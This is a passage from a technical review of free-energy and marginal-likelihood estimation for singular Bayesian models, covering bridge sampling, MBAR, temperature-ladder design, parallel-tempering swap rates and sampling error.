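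At β = 0 this is g, whose normalising constant must be known, and at β = 1 it is the posterior. Each ratio is now the average of the weights (likelihood × prior/g)^Δβ over draws at the hotter temperature. If g were exactly the posterior, the quantity in brackets would equal Z at every w, and one draw would give the exact answer. The closer g is to the posterior, the less the weights vary.

In the normal-mean example, a Gaussian reference can match the posterior exactly because the posterior is normal. The relative variance per draw is then zero, compared with 21 for a single jump from the prior. Posteriors in large regular models are close to normal, so a Gaussian reference should help there too.

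Fitting a Gaussian reference can make the estimate noisier when the posterior is singular. In the product model w1·w2, with a true mean of 0, 10,000 data points, weights between −1 and 1, and noise in the data ignored, the posterior is concentrated along a cross made of the two axes. Its mean is zero and its two weights are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the Gaussian with the same moments is round. This Gaussian wastes draws in the gaps between the arms of the cross and has very little density at their ends, where the posterior density is as high as at the centre. Importance weights at the ends are about 190 times those at the centre. The relative variance of a single jump from this Gaussian is 14.8, compared with 10.5 for a jump from the flat prior.

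A more flexible reference, such as a mixture of Gaussians, would need to follow the set of best parameters, which in a large singular model is unknown and may have many dimensions. Holder and colleagues faced a similar problem with evolutionary trees. Fan and colleagues' version assumes a fixed branching order. To let it vary, Holder and colleagues had to construct a distribution over trees, centred on one tree and using split probabilities from a pilot run. At the time, they had validated it only on small data sets.

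Another drawback is that the intermediate distributions are no longer power posteriors. The average energy along the path therefore doesn't have the λ/β plateau, so the path gives F but no direct estimate of the learning coefficient λ.

### Meeting in the middle

Stepping-stone sampling uses draws from only one end of each step. In 1976, Charles Bennett found a way to use draws from both ends while working on molecular simulation. Twenty years later, Meng and Wong developed the general statistical theory in *Simulating Ratios of Normalizing Constants via a Simple Identity*.

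Let q_a and q_b be two unnormalised densities with normalising constants Z_a and Z_b. Choose any function h for which the integral of q_a·q_b·h is finite and not zero. We can read that integral in two ways. It is Z_a times the average of q_b·h over draws from a, and it is also Z_b times the average of q_a·h over draws from b. Setting the two equal gives the bridge identity:

Z_b/Z_a = E_a[q_b·h]/E_b[q_a·h].

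Every choice of the bridge function h gives a valid estimator. If a is the hotter distribution and b the colder one, then h = 1/q_a gives the stepping-stone ratio and h = 1/q_b gives the reversed one. The choice h = 1/√(q_a·q_b) gives the geometric bridge, which reweights both sets of draws to the power posterior halfway between them:

Z(β′)/Z(β) = E_β[exp(−½Δβ · nL_n(w))]/E_β′[exp(+½Δβ · nL_n(w))].

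The relative variance per draw turns out to be the same for the top and the bottom. On the plateau, with N draws at each end, the ratio has a relative variance of about

2[((1+r)²/(4r))^λ − 1]/N.

This is finite for every r. The table gives N times the relative variance for the three choices.

| r | Hotter end, λ = ½ | Colder end, λ = ½ | Geometric bridge, λ = ½ | Hotter end, λ = 5 | Colder end, λ = 5 | Geometric bridge, λ = 5 |
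|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.061 | 0.155 | 0.041 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.155 | infinite | 0.121 | 3.2 | infinite | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.67 | infinite | 0.68 | 164 | infinite | 36 |
| 10 | 1.29 | infinite | 1.48 | 4,038 | infinite | 505 |

The bridge is most useful for large steps when λ is large. At λ = ½ and r = 10, it is slightly worse than using the hotter end alone. Although it appears to halve the variance for small steps, its total variance on a fine ladder is about the same as that of stepping-stone sampling, because each set of draws is used in the bridges on both sides and their errors add up.

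### The optimal bridge

Meng and Wong found the h that minimises the error when the draws are independent. With equal numbers of draws at both ends, it is

h = 1/(q_b + R·q_a), where R = Z_b/Z_a.

h depends on R, the ratio we want to estimate, so the estimator has to be iterative. We start with a guess for R, put it into h, calculate a new R from the bridge identity, and repeat until R stops changing. Each iteration reuses the same draws and energies, so it adds almost no computation. Micaletto credits Meng and Wong with the proof that the iteration converges from any starting value.

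For two power posteriors, the final answer has a simple interpretation. Write ΔF = F(β′) − F(β). The solution is the ΔF that makes

(average over hot draws of 1/(1 + exp(Δβ · nL_n(w) − ΔF))) = (average over cold draws of 1/(1 + exp(ΔF − Δβ · nL_n(w)))).

Suppose we mix the two sets of draws and use each draw's energy to predict which set it came from. The left side is the average probability we would assign to a hot draw being cold, and the right side is the average probability we would assign to a cold draw being hot. The estimated ΔF makes these two averages equal. Micaletto equivalently describes bridge sampling as fitting a logistic regression whose only unknown is the intercept.

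No term in these averages can exceed 1, so no single draw can inflate the estimate as it can in the harmonic mean. To apply bridge sampling to a single model, statisticians often use the posterior as one distribution and a normal density fitted to posterior draws as the other. Gronau and colleagues point out that importance sampling needs a fitted density with fatter tails than the posterior and the generalized harmonic mean needs one with thinner tails, while bridge sampling works with either. They also warn that a normal density may give unstable results when the posterior has many parameters and is clearly not normal.

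Bounded terms don't guarantee that the two distributions overlap. For a single jump between the prior and the posterior in the power-law model, with n = 1,000, N times the relative variance is as follows.

| Estimator | λ = ½ | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone, from the prior | 24 | 2.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Geometric bridge | 34 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Optimal bridge | 15 | 4.1 × 10⁷ |

At λ = 5, the optimal bridge has about 390 times less variance than the geometric bridge and about 6,300 times less than stepping-stone sampling, but it still needs far too many draws. Its relative variance grows roughly like (n/F)^λ, where F is the free energy above the minimum, which reduces the factor n^λ only by a power of log n.

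The improvement can be much larger when neither distribution covers the other. Micaletto considers two normal distributions with the same spread and means d standard deviations apart. Importance sampling needs about exp(d²/2) draws and the optimal bridge about exp(d²/8), ignoring factors that grow more slowly. At d = 6, importance sampling needs about 66 million draws and the bridge about 90. The bridge helps less with a prior and a posterior, because the prior already covers the posterior and is just too wide.

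### Pooling every temperature

Bennett's method compares two distributions at a time. On a ladder, draws at β = 0.1 also carry some information about β = 0.5, even with several temperatures in between. Shirts and Chodera showed how to use all of this information in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states* (2008), which introduced the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR).

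Pool the draws from all temperatures and forget which chain each one came from. As *Reweighting from the mixture distribution* (2017) explains, we can treat the pool as a sample from the mixture of all the power posteriors and apply importance sampling to that. If E_i is the energy of draw i and N_j is the number of draws at β_j, then

Z(β) = Σ_i exp(−βE_i)/[Σ_j N_j · exp(−β_j·E_i)/Z(β_j)].

The constants Z(β_j) also appear on the right-hand side, so one solves the equations for all temperatures on the ladder together, with Z(0) fixed at 1. The prior cancels, and the only inputs are the energies that thermodynamic integration already records. With two temperatures, the equations reduce to Bennett's method.

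After solving them, one can use the formula at any β, including temperatures where no chain ran. The same weights give the average energy at that β. One set of draws can therefore provide both F and a smooth curve for reading off λ, as long as the chains on either side of β overlap.

*Best Practices for Alchemical Free Energy Calculations* (2020), a guide for molecular simulation, states that MBAR has the lowest variance of any asymptotically unbiased estimator that uses these energies. That result is for a given set of draws. It doesn't show that the ladder was well chosen, and MBAR can't make up for a chain that has missed part of the posterior. On a fine ladder, where neighbouring temperatures overlap well, stepping-stone sampling usually gives nearly the same F from the same draws.

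### Checking the overlap

Software for bridge sampling usually reports a standard error. Micaletto and Vehtari (2025), in *Bridge Sampling Diagnostics*, show that this error can't exceed about 1.05, however wrong the estimate is. The bridge estimate is a ratio of two sample means, and the estimated relative variance of each mean is at most about 1, which happens when one draw contributes nearly all of the mean. The two variances therefore add up to at most about 2, which converts to a standard error of √(log 3), or about 1.05, on the log scale. When the reported error is near 1, the estimate may be off by any amount.

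They tested this on 41 models with reliable reference values, most of them from the public collection posteriordb, and on a regression with up to 100 covariates and a posterior far from normal. When the reported error was below 0.3, the 95% intervals contained the reference value 93% to 98% of the time. When the reported error was close to 1, the intervals contained it only 18% to 44% of the time. For a separate 933-parameter model of state election results, repeated estimates had a standard deviation of 4.8, while the reported error was about 1.0.

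The fitted normal density caused many of these failures. In the regression with 100 covariates and 4,000 posterior draws, the actual error was 5.4 times the reported one. For a model of test scores with 1,006 parameters, the standard method failed in all 100 repetitions. Micaletto and Vehtari improved the fit by combining the covariance of the draws with information from the gradient of the log posterior. On the 11 posteriordb models where the reported error had been least reliable, this reduced the actual error by factors of 23 to more than 1,000. But they still fit a single normal density, and only one posterior in their collection had strongly separated modes, so the results are weak evidence about singular models.

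Micaletto's 2026 paper relates the method's reliability to the effective overlap, which is roughly the number of draws that the best possible classifier would assign to the wrong distribution. Micaletto proves that the number of independent draws must grow in proportion to 1/overlap in the worst case, and that this many is enough for any pair of distributions. If the posterior draws come from a slow chain, the number needed also grows in proportion to the time the chain takes to produce a draw nearly independent of earlier ones.

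Micaletto recommends distrusting a run if its estimated effective overlap is below 10. When the overlap is poor, the standard error is about one over the square root of the effective overlap, so a value of 10 corresponds to an error of 0.32, close to the earlier threshold of 0.3. For the single jump between prior and posterior in the power-law model, reaching an effective overlap of 10 takes about 200 draws at each end when λ = ½ and about 400 million when λ = 5.

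A large overlap doesn't protect against a chain that has missed part of the posterior. Micaletto provides a test that can catch some samplers giving separate modes the wrong weight, but proves that no method can detect from the bridge output alone an error that is constant over the region of overlap. The product model with a true mean of ¼ has two separate curves of best parameters. If the chain stays on one of them and the user fits the normal density to its draws, the bridge measures only half of Z. The estimated F is then too high by log 2, or 0.69, and the reported error can still be small.

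## Where should the temperatures go, and what does a coarse grid cost?

Thermodynamic integration joins a finite number of points on the curve with straight lines, which causes an error that longer chains can't reduce. On the power-law model with λ = ½ and n = 1,000, ten evenly spaced intervals give a free energy of 18.1 when the true value is 3.57, even if every average is exact. Ten well-placed intervals and a better integration rule reduce the error to about 0.01.

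### Ten intervals on the power-law model

The draws at each temperature also give the slope of the curve, which is minus the variance of the energy. Friel, Hurn and Wyse (2014), in *Improving power posterior estimation of statistical evidence*, use these slopes to correct the trapezoid rule. From the trapezoid's value on an interval of width Δβ, they subtract

(Δβ)²/12 × (variance at the hot end − variance at the cold end).

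This replaces the straight line with the cubic curve that has the right height and slope at both ends. The extra computation is negligible.

The table applies both rules to four ladders. Friel and Pettitt chose the fifth powers, (i/10)⁵. Xie and colleagues recommended the quantiles of a Beta(0.3, 1) distribution, (i/10)^(1/0.3), for stepping-stone sampling. The geometric ladder has one interval from 0 to 1/n, then nine in which the upper end is 2.15 times the lower end.

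| Ladder | Lowest β above zero | Trapezoid | Corrected trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 0.1 | 18.1 | −56.0 |
| Beta(0.3, 1) quantiles | 0.00046 | 4.04 | 3.49 |
| Fifth powers | 0.00001 | 4.05 | 3.50 |
| Geometric from 1/n | 0.001 | 3.86 | 3.54 |

The plain trapezoid rule gives too high an estimate because the curve bends upwards, so a straight line between two of its points lies above it. The second derivative of the integrand is the third central moment of the energy, which is positive when the energy's long tail is on the high side. On the plateau the energy follows a Gamma distribution, so this moment is always positive, but it can be negative near β = 0. In the power-law model with λ above 1, the energy's long tail under the prior is on the low side, so the curve bends downwards at first and the trapezoid rule gives too low an estimate there.

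The corrected values are slightly too low because the true curve, λ/β, lies above the matching cubic. On the plateau, the true value therefore lies between the values the two rules give.

The correction fails badly on the even ladder. The corrected rule gives an area of −56, but the area can't be negative because the average excess energy can't be. The slope at β = 0 is −88,889, and it describes the curve only up to β of about 0.001, while the first interval extends to 0.1. If the correction is as large as the estimate, the ladder is too coarse for the correction to be used.

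Fifth powers do much better, but two of their ten intervals lie below β = 0.00032, where the curve is still almost flat. The grid then jumps by a factor of 4.2, from 0.0024 to 0.0102, just as the plateau begins. That interval and the next account for more than 60% of the trapezoidal rule's error.

### The error on the plateau

Take an interval from a to a·e^x on the plateau, where the excess energy is λ/β. The true area is λx. The trapezoid gives

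½(a·e^x − a)(λ/a + λ/(a·e^x)) = λ sinh x,

so the interval adds an error of λ(sinh x − x), or about λx³/6 when x is small. This doesn't depend on a. Because the error grows faster than x, unequal intervals cost more in total than equal ones, and the best ladder on the plateau is geometric.

With M geometric intervals from 1/n to 1, each has x = (log n)/M. The total error is about

λ(log n)³/(6M²).

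For λ = ½ and n = 1,000, the error is 27.5/M², so reducing it to 0.1 takes 17 intervals. With λ = 10, it takes about 40, even though the plateau is shorter. The number of intervals needed grows like √λ.

With ladders of the form (i/K)^c, the error grows faster with n than it does with a geometric ladder. The ratio between neighboring temperatures on the plateau is largest at the hot end, and a similar calculation gives an error of about λc³(n^(2/c) − 1)/(12K²). With c = 5, the error grows like n^0.4, and at n = 1,000,000 it is about six times the error of a geometric ladder with the same number of intervals.

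But a geometric ladder needs a starting point, and 1/n is not always a good one. In the normal-mean example with 100 data points and a prior variance of 10, the average excess energy falls from 500.5 at β = 0 to 45.5 at β = 1/n. The area under a straight line between those points is 2.73, but the true area is 1.20. The vague prior moves the start of the plateau down to about 0.001, so a ladder that starts at 0.01 misses it. Fifth-power spacing is less sensitive to this because it places points much closer to zero.

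### Integrating over log β

On the plateau, we can remove the error altogether by changing the variable. Since dβ = β d(log β), the area under the excess energy is also

∫ β × (average excess energy) d(log β).

On the plateau the integrand is now the constant λ, which the trapezoid rule integrates exactly. This method gives 3.567 on the geometric ladder in the table, compared with a true value of 3.575. The first interval still uses the ordinary rule because log 0 is infinite. A multiplicity above 1 adds little error, because the integrand then varies only slowly along the plateau.

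The method requires subtracting a reference energy E_ref, such as the energy at the best parameter found, from the average energy before integrating. At the end, we add it back:

F = E_ref + ∫₀¹ (E_β[nL_n(w)] − E_ref) dβ.

Without the subtraction, the integrand contains β·E_min, which grows exponentially in log β. The trapezoid rule in log β overestimates the area under this term by a fraction of about x²/12, or 4.9% on this ladder. In the normal-mean example, where E_min is 141.39, that is an error of 6.9, twice the 3.45 we want to measure. After the subtraction, an error of 1 in the reference adds an error of only 0.05 to the estimate. The trapezoid rule in β doesn't need the subtraction, because it integrates a constant exactly.

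Simpson's rule, which fits parabolas through successive triples of points, also benefits from a change of variable. Lartillot and Philippe used it with evenly spaced β, which gives 12.7 on the power-law model. If we instead write β = s⁵ and space s evenly, the temperatures are again the fifth powers, and Simpson's rule gives 3.62. Its error in integrating the baseline is then below 0.01, for an E_min of 141.39. Hug and colleagues later paired Simpson's rule with a temperature ladder that adapts to the curve.

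### The correction and the adaptive ladder on real data

Friel, Hurn and Wyse also proposed an algorithm that chooses the temperatures as it runs. It starts with β = 0 and β = 1, draws the tangent to the curve at each, and puts the next temperature where the tangents cross. It then repeats this step in the interval with the largest product of width and drop in average energy. If sampling noise or an inflection puts the crossing outside the interval, the algorithm uses a weighted average of the two ends.

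On the power-law model, with exact averages, the first crossing is at β = 0.0037, near the start of the plateau. The tangents to λ/β at a and b cross at 2ab/(a + b), which is close to 2a when b is much larger, so each temperature after that is roughly double the previous one. The resulting ten intervals give 3.86 with the plain trapezoid and 3.54 with the correction. This matches the geometric ladder, without a starting point chosen in advance.

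Friel and colleagues tested the methods on the pine regressions, where the evidence is known exactly. They ran 10,000 iterations at each temperature and repeated the test 100 times. The table shows the average error in the free energy for the density model.

| Intervals | Fifth powers, plain | Fifth powers, corrected | Adaptive, plain | Adaptive, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.657 | −0.097 | +0.436 | −0.043 |
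| 20 | +0.163 | −0.004 | +0.113 | −0.006 |
| 50 | +0.026 | 0.000 | +0.025 | +0.004 |

The signs are the same as in the power-law model. Going from 10 to 20 intervals cuts the plain error by a factor of 4, as the 1/M² law predicts. The correction matters more than the placement. At 50 intervals, the remaining error is comparable to the sampling error of a single run, about 0.01.

The Pima logistic regressions are harder because the priors are vague. With ten intervals, temperatures at fifth powers and the plain trapezoid rule, the estimated free energy was too high by 3.64 for the model with four predictors and by 4.18 for the model with five. Thermodynamic integration had almost the same errors in the later comparison with WBIC, so a coarse ladder probably explains nearly all of its poor result there. With 20 adaptive intervals and the correction, the absolute errors fell to 0.04 and 0.05.

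Stepping-stone sampling had errors below 0.04 on the same models even with ten intervals. With 50 or more intervals, corrected thermodynamic integration on the adaptive ladder had a slightly smaller total error than stepping-stone sampling with fifth powers. But this ranking is uncertain, because the reference values came from one long run of thermodynamic integration with a sampling error of probably around 0.01 or 0.02.

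### Estimating the grid error

Because the integrand never increases with β, its values at the two ends of an interval are upper and lower bounds for everything in between. Adding up rectangles of each height gives an upper and a lower bound on F, apart from sampling error. The gap between them on one interval is

Δβ × (average energy at the hot end − average energy at the cold end),

which equals the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two power posteriors, the sum of the divergences in both directions. (Friel and colleagues print this identity with an extra factor of 2.) Vitoratou and Ntzoufras describe the same relation for the whole path, where the drop in the curve from β = 0 to β = 1 is the symmetrised divergence between the prior and the posterior.

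The bounds are safe but wide. Friel and colleagues computed them for normal mixtures fitted to the velocities of 82 galaxies. These mixtures are singular models, and their average log-likelihood under the prior is about −430,000 here. With 200 adaptive intervals, the log evidence was −228.84 for three components, with bounds of −229.86 and −227.87, and −229.31 for four components, with bounds of −230.59 and −228.09. The two ranges mostly overlap, so we can't tell from them which model is better, although the actual grid error is probably much smaller. On a geometric ladder, the gap between the bounds shrinks only like 1/M, while the trapezoid rule's error shrinks like 1/M².

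A sharper check, which needs no variances or new draws, is to drop every other temperature and integrate again. Peña and Jenkins (2025), in *Closing the Evidence Gap*, use the difference between the two results to estimate the grid error in reddemcee, their general-purpose software for parallel tempering. With the trapezoid rule, halving the number of intervals multiplies the error by about 4, so the error of the finer grid is about a third of the difference. In the power-law model, five intervals at fifth powers give 5.40 and ten give 4.05. A third of the difference is 0.45, close to the true error of 0.47, and subtracting it from 4.05 gives 3.60.

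Peña and Jenkins also replace the straight lines with a piecewise cubic curve that can't overshoot its data points. One of their tests has two parameters and a likelihood that peaks along two circles, so the model is singular, with λ = ½. With 16 temperatures, the trapezoid rule overestimated F by 0.087 and the cubic by 0.003. On a narrow curved valley with 24 temperatures, the trapezoid rule's error was 0.42 and the cubic's was 0.057, while stepping-stone sampling was within 0.005. Most of their tests have only two or three parameters, so they are weak evidence about large models.

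Probabilistic integration treats the unknown parts of the curve as random. In *Probabilistic Integration*, Briol, Oates and colleagues (2017) put a Gaussian process prior (a distribution over functions) on the integrand, condition it on the computed values and obtain a distribution for the integral. If the prior is Brownian motion, the mean of that distribution equals the trapezoid rule's estimate. They name thermodynamic integration with many candidate models as one application.

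The width of the distribution is a reliable guide to the error only if the prior suits the curve. Briol and colleagues point out that, for a fixed prior, the width depends on where the points are but not on the values there. If the prior is Brownian motion of scale σ, the variance of the integral is σ² times the sum of the cubed interval widths, divided by 12. The standard deviation is then 0.029σ for ten even intervals and 0.087σ for ten intervals with endpoints at fifth powers. On the power-law model, the even ladder's error is about 30 times larger than the fifth-power ladder's, although its standard deviation is a third as large. Brownian motion assumes that the curve varies equally quickly everywhere, but this curve is much steeper near zero. Subtracting a reference energy and working in log β would make that assumption more reasonable.

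### Thermodynamic length

The width of an interval in β is a poor guide to how much the power posterior changes across it. A better measure is the thermodynamic length, the integral of the energy's standard deviation over β:

ℓ = ∫ √Var_β[nL_n(w)] dβ.

For a small step, the symmetrised divergence between neighbouring temperatures is about (Δβ)² times the variance, which is the square of the step's thermodynamic length. If K steps cover a total length ℓ, these squares add up to at least ℓ²/K, with equality when all steps are equally long. Spacing the temperatures evenly in thermodynamic length therefore minimises the gap between the rectangle bounds.

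On the plateau, the standard deviation is √λ/β, so the length from a to b is √λ · log(b/a). Steps of equal length therefore have equal ratios of β, which makes the ladder geometric. Physicists have long known that a geometric ladder suits a system with constant heat capacity, and on the plateau the heat capacity is λ. With λ = ½ and n = 1,000, the whole power-law curve has a length of about 4.8. Only about 0.3 of that length lies below β = 1/n, so the prior-dominated range needs few temperatures.

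The trapezoid rule's error depends on how sharply the curve bends, so spacing temperatures at equal lengths doesn't always minimise it. On a fine ladder, the error is smallest when the density of temperatures is proportional to the cube root of the curve's second derivative. On the plateau this density is proportional to 1/β, as it is for equal lengths, but elsewhere the two can differ.

### Swap rates in singular models

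If the chains swap parameters through parallel tempering, the ladder also has to let the swaps succeed. Kenji Nagata and Sumio Watanabe worked out the average swap rate for singular models. For small steps it is about

1 − (Δβ/β) · Γ(λ+½)/(√π · Γ(λ)).

This follows from the Gamma law for the energy. A swap always succeeds if the hot chain has the lower energy. In equilibrium, swaps out of that arrangement are as frequent as swaps into it, so the average swap rate is twice the probability that the hot chain has the lower energy.

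Let the hot chain be at β and the cold chain at β′. Multiplying each chain's excess energy by its own inverse temperature gives two independent Gamma variables with shape λ and rate 1. The share of the hot chain's variable in their sum, B, has a Beta(λ, λ) distribution. The hot chain has the lower energy when B is below β/(β + β′), so

swap rate = 2 × Probability(B < β/(β + β′)).

This is exact on the plateau. When the temperatures are equal, the threshold is ½ and the rate is 1. A small step Δβ lowers the threshold by Δβ/(4β), and the density of B at ½ is 2Γ(λ+½)/(√π · Γ(λ)). Twice the product of these two quantities is the amount that Nagata and Watanabe's formula subtracts from 1.

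The table shows the exact rates for three ratios r = β′/β.

| r | λ = ½ | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 87% | 53% | 37% |
| 2 | 78% | 29% | 13% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.1% | 0.0003% |

The swap rate depends on the temperatures only through their ratio, so a geometric ladder gives equal swap rates along the plateau. When λ is large, Γ(λ+½)/Γ(λ) is close to √λ, and a small step lowers the swap rate below 1 by about the step's thermodynamic length divided by √π. A singular model with a small λ can therefore use a much sparser ladder than a regular model with the same number of parameters.

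*Experimental Analysis of Exchange Ratio in Exchange Monte Carlo Method* compares the theoretical swap rate with measured rates to verify the formula, and proposes using the formula to check whether the chains have converged. That check needs a value for λ. When λ is unknown, one could solve for it from the measured swap rate and compare the result with the value from the curve's height. If the two values disagree, the chains may not have converged, or the temperatures may lie outside the plateau.

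λ also affects the moves within each chain. Nagata and Mototake (2024), in *Algebraic Geometrical Analysis of Metropolis Algorithm*, derive how often a Metropolis chain accepts large steps in one coordinate when the model is singular. Replacing their n with nβ gives the acceptance rate at each temperature. For a normal mean it falls like 1/√(nβ), but for the product of two weights it falls only like 1/log(nβ). A rule that shrinks the step size like 1/√β, as one would for a regular model, therefore makes the steps needlessly small at the cold end.

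### Tuning the ladder automatically

Geometric ladders are still common. Kato, Kashiwamura and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian estimation of coupling strength and heterogeneity in a coupled oscillator model*, use 50 temperatures, one at zero and the rest separated by a factor of 1.5. Their model has two parameters, so if it is regular, λ = 1 and the plateau's swap rate is 80%. *GPU-Accelerated Sequential Monte Carlo for Bayesian Spectral Analysis* (2026) gives tens to a few hundred temperatures as the typical range for Bayesian analysis of spectra.

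A geometric ladder is the right choice only when the heat capacity is constant. *Mixed-dimensional quantum Monte Carlo studies of M-point moiré materials* (2026) derives that even spacing in √β gives equal swap rates, which corresponds to a heat capacity proportional to β. If the heat capacity has a sharp peak where the integrand changes abruptly, the ladder needs extra temperatures there.

Most automatic methods start from a simple ladder and adjust it until neighbouring swap rates are equal. An early version, in *Domain-Wall Free-Energy of Spin Glass Models*, moves every second temperature to equalise its swap rates with its two neighbours, then does the same for the others. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) similarly equalises swap rates, starting from a geometric ladder, to sample text from language models. *Two-dimensional Parallel Tempering for Constrained Optimization* (2025)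 instead builds the ladder one temperature at a time, with each step inversely proportional to the measured standard deviation of the energy. This gives steps of equal thermodynamic length, and on the plateau each temperature is a fixed multiple of the previous one.

The benefit of tuning depends on the problem. *Refined Gradient-Based Temperature Optimization for the Replica-Exchange Monte-Carlo Method* (2026) tunes the ladder by gradient descent. On a two-dimensional Ising model, a standard model of magnetism with a phase transition, this made the median time for a chain's parameters to travel the ladder and back 57.7% shorter than with a geometric ladder. Peña and Jenkins compared five adaptive rules, including equal swap rates and equal thermodynamic length. On the two circles, all five produced between 3,600 and 3,730 effective draws per second, a difference within the noise. On the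 curved valley, four rules produced about 14,000, while a rule based on the distance that swaps cover in parameter space produced 6,400. Changing the temperatures during a run can distort the samples, so Peña and Jenkins freeze the ladder halfway through and discard the earlier draws.

A temperature ladder tuned for swapping can be far too coarse for the trapezoid rule. Atchadé, Roberts and Rosenthal prove that, under certain conditions, the best spacing for movement between temperatures gives a swap rate of about 23.4%. On the plateau with λ = ½, that rate corresponds to a factor of 29 between neighbouring temperatures, and the trapezoid rule overestimates the free energy by 5.5 on each such interval. With λ = 10, the factor is 1.7 and the error is 0.27 per interval, or about 2.2 over the whole plateau when n = 1,000. Users who tune for swaps can reduce this error by adding temperatures,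 integrating over log β, or computing F from the same draws by stepping-stone or bridge sampling.

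## What does sampling error cost, and when does it stay hidden?

A better ladder or integration rule can remove most of the grid error, but each point on the curve is still an average over a finite number of draws. On the plateau, the resulting random error depends only on λ, log n and the effective sample size S, and is nearly the same for every method described so far. This assumes the chains have visited every region of parameter space that matters. If they have missed one, F can be wrong by tens of units while its reported standard error stays below 1.

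### The random error in F

Suppose the chain at β_k gives S_k effective draws, and the energy there has standard deviation σ_k. Thermodynamic integration adds up the average energies, each multiplied by the width h_k of the range of β that it represents. If the chains are independent, the variance of the result is

Σ h_k²σ_k²/S_k.

Malnati, Kralj and Olum (2026), in *Adaptive Model-Switch Thermodynamic Integration*, minimise this sum for a fixed total number of draws S. The best S_k is proportional to h_kσ_k, which makes the variance (Σ h_kσ_k)²/S. On a fine ladder, the sum in brackets is the thermodynamic length ℓ, which is √λ · log n for a plateau from β = 1/n to β = 1, so

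variance of F ≈ λ(log n)²/S.

On a geometric ladder, h_k is proportional to β_k and σ_k to 1/β_k. The product h_k σ_k is therefore constant, so every temperature should get the same number of draws.

Spreading the draws evenly over β is much worse. The variance of F is then 1/S times the area under the energy's variance curve. That area equals the total drop in the integrand, which is also the symmetrised divergence between the prior and the posterior. *Recursive Pathways* makes a related point.

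*Recursive Pathways to Marginal Likelihood Estimation with Prior-Sensitivity Analysis* (2013) credits Lefebvre, Steele and Vandal with showing that the method's error depends to first order on this divergence. In the power-law model with λ = ½ and n = 1,000, the divergence is 333 and ℓ² is about 23, so spreading the draws evenly takes about 14 times as many draws for the same accuracy.

Malnati and colleagues tested the allocation rule on a path between the posteriors of two models, one with a single random signal and one with two. The exact log Bayes factor was 28.202. With 100,000 temperatures and independent draws, evenly spaced temperatures gave estimates with a standard deviation of 0.097 over 100 repeats. Placing the temperatures in proportion to the measured σ reduced it to 0.036. Even spacing would need about seven times as many draws to match that. They also point out that spreading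 the draws over many nearby temperatures, instead of taking several at each, leaves the variance almost unchanged and nearly eliminates the grid error.

Stepping-stone sampling has the same variance on a fine ladder. For a small step x in log β, each ratio has a relative variance of about λx² per draw. With M steps of size (log n)/M and S/M draws at each, the total is again λ(log n)²/S. This approximation requires √λ · x, the thermodynamic length of one step, to be well below 1.

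WBIC takes all S of its draws at β = 1/log n, where the energy has variance λ(log n)², so its sampling variance is also λ(log n)²/S.

If λ = 100 and n = 1,000,000, then log n is 13.8, and the formula gives the estimate of F a standard error of 4.4 with 1,000 effective draws. Reducing the standard error to 1 takes about 19,000 effective draws, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 1.9 million. With 1,000 effective draws each, two such models can be reliably separated only if their free energies differ by well over 10 units.

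A ladder is still useful because it measures the part of F that depends on the prior. In the power-law model with these values, F is 1,017.8, while λ log n is 1,381.6. WBIC is therefore too high by 364, about 80 times its sampling error. The ladder doesn't have this bias. Its standard error, about 3.0, is also smaller than the formula gives, because the plateau begins at β ≈ 0.0001 instead of 1/n.

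### The random error in λ

At any temperature on the plateau, multiplying a draw's excess energy by β gives a number with mean λ and variance λ. This follows from the Gamma law. If the energy of the best parameter is known, the average of S such numbers has variance

λ/S,

whether the draws come from one temperature or from a wide window. For λ = 100, a thousand draws give a standard error of 0.32, and spreading them over a ladder doesn't reduce it. The ladder does show whether a plateau exists, which a single temperature can't.

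Usually the best energy is unknown, and λ has to come from the slope of average energy against 1/β. With two temperatures whose ratio is r, and the draws divided between them in the best way, the variance is

(λ/S) · ((r+1)/(r−1))².

The extra factor is 441 for r = 1.1, 9 for r = 2 and 1.5 for r = 10. The temperatures therefore need to be widely spaced, but there don't need to be many of them. Draws at intermediate temperatures help check that the points lie on a straight line, but they would reduce the error more at the two ends.

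More sampling also can't remove the noise that comes from the data set. In Watanabe's theorem, that noise adds a variance of up to λβ/2 to the height-based estimate of λ. At β = 1/log n, the sampling variance falls below this bound once the number of draws S exceeds 2 log n, which is about 28 when n is a million. In models where the data noise is near the bound, running the chain longer soon stops improving the estimate.

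### Correlated draws

S in these formulas is the number of effective draws. If a chain needs τ steps to produce the equivalent of one independent draw of the energy, N steps give S = N/τ. τ usually varies with temperature, and the best number of steps at each temperature is then proportional to h_kσ_k√τ_k. Suppose τ is 1 on the hot half of a geometric ladder and 100 on the cold half. Running equal numbers of steps at every temperature gives a variance 50.5 times that of the same number of independent draws, and the best allocation reduces this factor to 30.3.

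Malnati and colleagues repeated their test with MCMC, changing β after every step. They ran one sweep from β = 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 0, and averaged the two to reduce the lag that Lartillot and Philippe had described. They put τ at about 100, so 100,000 steps in each direction counted as 1,000 effective draws. The estimates averaged 29.32, which is 1.12 too high. With 100 repeats, the standard error of that average is 0.11, so the difference isn't due to chance. The sweeps were too fast, and averaging the two directions didn't cancel the lag.

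With 10 million steps, the average was 28.206 and the standard deviation was 0.021. The error estimated from a single run was larger, at 0.036, probably because that estimate applied the longest autocorrelation time found on the path to the whole path.

Swaps in parallel tempering correlate the errors at different temperatures, so summing the chains' separate variances can give the wrong total. Running the whole ladder several times from independent starting points and comparing the values of F avoids this problem.

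### Control variates

Control variates can reduce the noise without more draws. The method adds to the energy a multiple of a function c(w) whose average under the power posterior is known to be zero. The average stays the same, but if c tends to be low when the energy is high, much of the variation cancels. The best multiple reduces the variance to a fraction 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between c and the energy.

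Oates, Papamarkou and Girolami (2014), in *The controlled thermodynamic integral for Bayesian model comparison*, build c from the gradient of the log density, which many samplers compute anyway. Up to a constant factor, it is

c(w) = ΔP(w) + ∇P(w) · ∇log p_β(w),

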